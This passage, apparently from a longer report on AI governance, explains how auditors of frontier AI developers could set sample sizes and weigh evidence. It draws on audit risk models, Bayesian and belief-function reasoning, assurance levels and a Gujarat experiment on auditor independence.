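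Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of verification that are meant to be largely independent. Three rely on equipment: features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A fault in a power meter is unlikely to affect what an engineer says in an interview, so agreement between the two is strong evidence. An unused whistleblower line and uneventful interviews are less independent, because fear of dismissal may keep the same employees quiet in both. If that fear explains why nobody used the line, the interviews add little reassurance.

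## Deciding how much to check and how sure to be

An auditor that has found the right records and traced its sources still has to decide how many records to check and how firmly to state the result. Since the 1970s, financial auditors have chosen in advance how large a chance of missing something serious they will accept, then worked out how much checking brings the chance down to that level.

### The audit risk model

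In an audit of company accounts, audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to matter to readers. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (PCAOB is the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies) relates it to three other risks. Inherent risk is how likely a material misstatement is before any of the company's own checks. Control risk is how likely those checks are to let it through. Detection risk is how likely the auditor's tests are to miss it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, multiplies these risks as an aid to planning:

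audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

To apply this to a developer's conduct, the auditor first has to define a material breach. Suppose it means that 5% or more of a year's internal deployments had no safety test. The auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that staff would skip that many tests if nothing stopped them, and a 50% chance that the company's release gate, the sign-off a team needs before it deploys, would let them. If the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, its detection risk can be as high as 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, which means its checks can miss a material breach one time in eight.

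The auditor can divide the 0.125 detection risk between tests. If comparing computing logs with the test calendar would miss half of such breaches, a check of individual test records can miss up to a quarter of those, since 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If a better release gate reduced control risk to 20%, the auditor could do less testing, because the allowed detection risk would rise to 31%.

The 0.8 and the 0.5 are hard to estimate separately. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, compared the task to asking an airport security worker how many passengers would carry guns if there were no checks. The worker has only seen passengers who expect the checks and behave differently because of them. Kinney preferred a single estimate of the chance that a serious error arises and gets past the company's controls, which is 40% here. A single estimate also suits an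 auditor who has never seen a developer's staff work without a release gate.

### The chance of a breach after a clean audit

The 5% is the chance, before the audit starts, that a breach will happen, get past the gate and escape the auditor. A reader of a clean report wants to know how likely a breach is given that result. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, points out that the first is a joint probability and the second a conditional one, and that Bayes' theorem connects them.

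In the example, 40% of developers have a material breach when the auditor arrives. The auditor misses an eighth of these breaches, so 5% of all developers get a clean audit despite having one. The 60% with no material breach also get clean audits, which brings the total to 65%. A developer with a clean audit therefore has a 0.05 / 0.65 = 7.7% chance of having a material breach.

The gap grows with the initial chance of a breach. In each row of this table, the auditor has followed the model and aimed for an audit risk of 5%.

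| Chance of a breach before the auditor's tests | Detection risk the model allows | Chance of a breach after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 20% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 50% |

In the second row, the auditor would need a detection risk of 7.9% instead of 12.5% to bring the chance after a clean audit down to 5%.

Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, made a harsher version of this objection. He assumed that the auditor also looks at what the company's controls have caught. If they have caught nothing, then either a breach arose and slipped past everyone (5%) or none arose (20%), so the chance of a breach is 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. Kinney replied that a more complete formula would also count the errors that the controls had caught, which gives the 7.7% on these figures. An auditor that hasn't seen the gate's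 history should use 7.7%, but one that has read it and found that the gate never stopped anything should use 20%, because the gate may be broken.

False alarms matter too. If the auditor's tests wrongly signal a breach at 10% of compliant developers, fewer compliant developers get clean audits, and the chance of a breach despite a clean audit rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.54) = 8.5%.

Kinney defended the old formula in one respect, arguing that an auditor who strongly expects a serious error probably wouldn't look for a clean sample and would instead estimate the size of the error. The same advice applies to the last two rows of the table. If a breach is 80% likely, the auditor should measure how many tests the developer skipped.

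### Leaving some belief uncommitted

Both calculations treat 0.8 as an 80% chance of a breach. An auditor might mean only that it has a little evidence of good conduct and otherwise doesn't know. The theory of belief functions, which Glenn Shafer published in 1976 and later applied to auditing with Rajendra Srivastava, can express this. It gives each piece of evidence three numbers that add up to 1: support for "no breach", support for "breach", and a remainder that supports neither. The belief in a breach is the support for it, and its plausibility is that support plus the remainder.

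Suppose the developer's history gives 0.2 support to "no breach", the release gate gives 0.5, the auditor's clean tests give 0.875, and none of them supports "breach". When independent pieces of evidence all point the same way, their uncommitted remainders multiply, so 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.05 stays uncommitted. The belief in a breach is zero and its plausibility is 5%. On this reading, the old formula correctly gives the plausibility of a breach.

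An anonymous complaint then gives 0.3 support to "breach" and leaves 0.7 uncommitted. To combine it with the earlier evidence, the auditor multiplies each of the complaint's numbers by each of the earlier ones, discards the product of the contradictory pair (0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285) and rescales the other products to sum to 1. Support for "no breach" becomes 93.0%, support for "breach" becomes 2.1%, and 4.9% stays uncommitted. The plausibility of a breach is the sum of the last two, 7.0%.

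With belief functions, an auditor with no evidence doesn't have to invent a prior. It reports a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100%. But if the auditor signs off only when the chance of a breach is below 5%, the belief of 2.1% passes and the plausibility of 7.0% fails, and the theory doesn't say which to use. The 5% from the first calculation also came out so low because nothing in that calculation counted against the developer. If the auditor knows that deadlines give staff a strong reason to skip tests, that is evidence for a breach and needs its own number. Belief functions seem a good way to record how thin the evidence is, but an auditor choosing between signing off and investigating will still need a probability.

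### How many records to draw

Detection risk determines how many records to check. If a share p of the records is missing, and the auditor draws n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the records an auditor expects are missing, checking for 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the auditor notices each gap only with probability d, the calculation uses p × d in place of p, the share of records missing. An auditor who notices only half the gaps therefore needs to check for 119 records to have the same chance.

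| Share of records missing | Records needed if the auditor notices every gap | Records needed if it notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

If the auditor notices every gap, achieving the 12.5% detection risk above takes a sample of 41 records. The 7.9% risk that brings the chance of a breach after a clean audit down to 5% takes 50, and the 2.6% required by Leslie's stricter calculation takes 71. The choice of formula therefore changes the sample by up to 30 records, which matters little if a program can read them but adds 30 days of work if each one takes an engineer a day.

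The size of the company hardly affects how many deployments an auditor needs to sample, unless the company is small. If a developer has only 100 deployments in a year, five of them untested, the auditor needs to sample 45.

PCAOB's standard uses a similar example, in which 60 items without a fault support the conclusion that the fault rate is below 5%. Kinney explained that an earlier American standard included the figure of 60 to show auditors that samples of five or ten were too small, not as a rule. An auditor willing to accept one missing record needs a larger sample. If 5% of records are missing, a sample of 60 will include at most one of them 19% of the time, and reducing that risk to 5% takes a sample of 93.

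A single gap also should not always count as failure. The careful developer in the release-test example skips 5% of its tests, so a sample of 59 would contain no gaps only 5% of the time. To catch developers that skip 15% or more, the auditor could instead draw 60 records and accept up to four gaps. A developer that skips 15% would then pass 4% of the time, and the careful one 82%. The careful developer would fail the other 18% of the time, but the auditor can usually clear up these false alarms by drawing more records.

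How strongly a clean sample supports a tolerable error rate depends on which higher rates the auditor considers possible. *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) discusses a sample of 99 purchase orders, none with a wrong signature, where the auditor tolerates errors in up to 3%. The usual significance test assumes that the error rate is tolerable and can only produce evidence against this, so it can't measure how strongly a perfect sample supports it. The paper recommends the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over the error rates each hypothesis allows. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the perfect sample is about 650 times as probable with a tolerable rate as with an intolerable one. If the auditor rules out rates above 10% beforehand, the factor is only about 47, because a perfect sample is more likely at an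 error rate of 5% than at 50%.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the auditor is equally likely to draw any record. If the developer chooses the records and knows where its gaps are, it can hand over 59 complete ones every time.

Clustering doesn't make breaches harder to find if the auditor draws each record at random from the whole company. Suppose a company has 20 teams of equal size, and one skipped all its tests while the others skipped none. Then 5% of the test records are missing, and 59 random draws have a 95% chance of finding a gap. But if the auditor saves effort by choosing three teams at random and reading 20 records from each, it has only a 15% chance of choosing the team that skipped its tests. Similarly, an auditor that reads every record from March, and no others, will miss a breach that happened only in June.

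An incomplete list is worse, because a sample drawn from it can't include the missing items. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that leaves some sales out of its books. The auditor won't find them by checking the recorded sales and should start from the shipping documents instead. An auditor of an AI developer should likewise start from deployments, using staff account logs or a cloud provider's bills, and look for the test that matches each one. Starting from the list of tests wouldn't reveal deployments that were never tested.

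Sometimes the developer can't produce a record that the auditor has selected for the sample. The PCAOB tells auditors of company controls to consider why, and ordinarily to count the item as a failure if no other procedure can settle it. Substituting another record would hide the gap. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

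The figure of 119 records is also based on the assumption that the auditor's misses are independent, so that missing one gap doesn't make it more likely to miss the next. If there is a 50% chance that this developer backdates its records so well that the auditor never notices any gap, the chance of finding a breach can't rise above 50%, however many records the auditor reads. To do better, the auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as the computing logs.

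### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditing standards describe the strength of a conclusion in words. Reasonable assurance is the level of an ordinary financial audit, and with it an auditor might write that, in its opinion, the developer tested its deployments as promised. The PCAOB defines reasonable assurance as what the auditor obtains by reducing audit risk to "an appropriately low level", without giving a figure. Leslie remarked that the 5% used as an illustration in an earlier American standard seemed to have become a set figure anyway. Limited assurance requires less work and supports a weaker statement, such as that nothing had come to the auditor's attention to suggest the developer had not tested its deployments as promised.

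An auditor's statement that it found no gaps can be true and still be nearly useless. If 5% of records are missing, an auditor that checks ten has a 60% chance of finding no gap. Readers need to know how much the auditor checked before they can interpret a finding of no gaps.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make this explicit. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. These levels are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator may examine.

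| Level | Time | What the conclusion takes on trust | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks | most of what the company says | achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | months | that the sampled areas are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | several years, continuous | that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | not yet feasible |
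| AAL-4, very high | continuous | that the hardware supply and cryptographic tools are sound and nobody has invented a new way to cheat | not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

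AAL-1 is too low for a question about conduct, because the auditor can't detect a gap between a company's documents and what its staff do. A skipped test with tidy paperwork would pass. At AAL-2 the auditor can confirm that a company followed its release gate for a particular deployment and can catch carelessness, but would probably miss a long-running effort to conceal breaches. An auditor that suspects deliberate concealment therefore needs one of the levels that did not yet exist in January, or has to say that its conclusion assumes good faith.

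Real audits don't fit the levels neatly. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack read the agents' raw reasoning, which is deeper access than "limited" suggests, but they had less time than an AAL-1 audit. Listing what the auditor trusted is more useful than giving only the level.

### Who pays the auditor

All these calculations assume that the auditor reports what it finds. An experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, tested what happens to that assumption when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on all 473 plants that were subject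 to private audits in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
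- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect to be checked. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

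Even if every plant in the 7% was truly over the limit, the auditors missed 52 of every 59 violators, a detection risk of 88%. In that case, a report of compliance lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56% (52/93).

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more violations under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions, but the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

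Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the source of the payment mattered by itself. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and expected that some parts wouldn't work on their own. Paying auditors from a central fund, for instance, wouldn't stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

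AI evaluators depend on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. The White House accord and the Illinois law both let the developer hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. The comparison is limited, because Gujarat's audits were a cheap commodity and an AI evaluator has a public reputation to lose. But even an evaluator the developer doesn't pay needs to be invited back, so a central fund alone wouldn't remove the pressure to please the developer. Random assignment would do more, because the developer couldn't replace an auditor it disliked, though there are few qualified evaluators to assign.

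Repeat checks look like the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. A second team could redo a random fifth of an auditor's record checks without warning. The two sets of results would be easier to compare than in Gujarat, where emissions vary from week to week, because a stored log shouldn't change. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, funds run by regulators and an industry levy as other ways to pay auditors, but don't yet recommend any of them because there is so little evidence on how they work.

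A reader can include doubts about the auditor's independence in the calculation. If there is a 20% chance that the auditor would give a clean report whatever it found, then in the audit risk example the chance that a breach leads to a finding falls from 87.5% to 70%, and the chance of a breach after a clean report rises from 7.7% to 0.12 / 0.72 = 16.7%. A larger sample could lower this to 11.8% at best, which is the figure if an honest auditor would catch every breach.

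### Writing the conclusion

An audit conclusion should contain a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions it relies on and a date or event after which it lapses. For the release-test example, the auditor might write this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | From January to June 2026, at least 95% of the developer's internal deployments had a safety-test record dated before staff first used the model. |
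| Evidence | We drew 59 of 640 deployments at random from the cloud provider's bills. All 59 had such a record. If 5% had lacked one, we would have found a gap more than 95% of the time. |
| Assumptions | The bills cover every deployment. We would have recognised a backdated record. The developer didn't know which deployments we would draw. |
| Expiry | As a guide to later conduct, this lapses on 30 June 2027, or when the developer changes its release process. |

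The auditor saw only records, so its claim is only about records. To claim that the tests took place, it would have to compare the records with computing logs. It also shouldn't write that it is 95% sure of the claim, because 95% is the chance that it would have found a gap if the claim were false. How sure it should be also depends on how likely it thought a breach was before checking. An auditor that thought a material breach 40% likely beforehand would think it about 3% likely after finding no gaps, assuming compliant developers never have gaps, and should report both figures.

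The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the developer's objections in the audit record so that readers can see how the auditor answered them.

How long a conclusion stays valid depends on its subject. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because models and attacks on them change quickly. Assurance about logging and access controls lasts longer, and assurance about who may approve or stop a release lasts longest. If there is a 10% chance each month that a developer changes its release process in a way that matters, there is a 53% chance that no such change has happened after six months. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically when a stated assumption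 fails, so somebody has to keep checking the assumptions.

The part of the claim about January to June can turn out to be wrong, even though it doesn't go out of date. If the auditor learns in October that the bills left out one of the developer's data centres, it should withdraw the claim and say so wherever it published the original.
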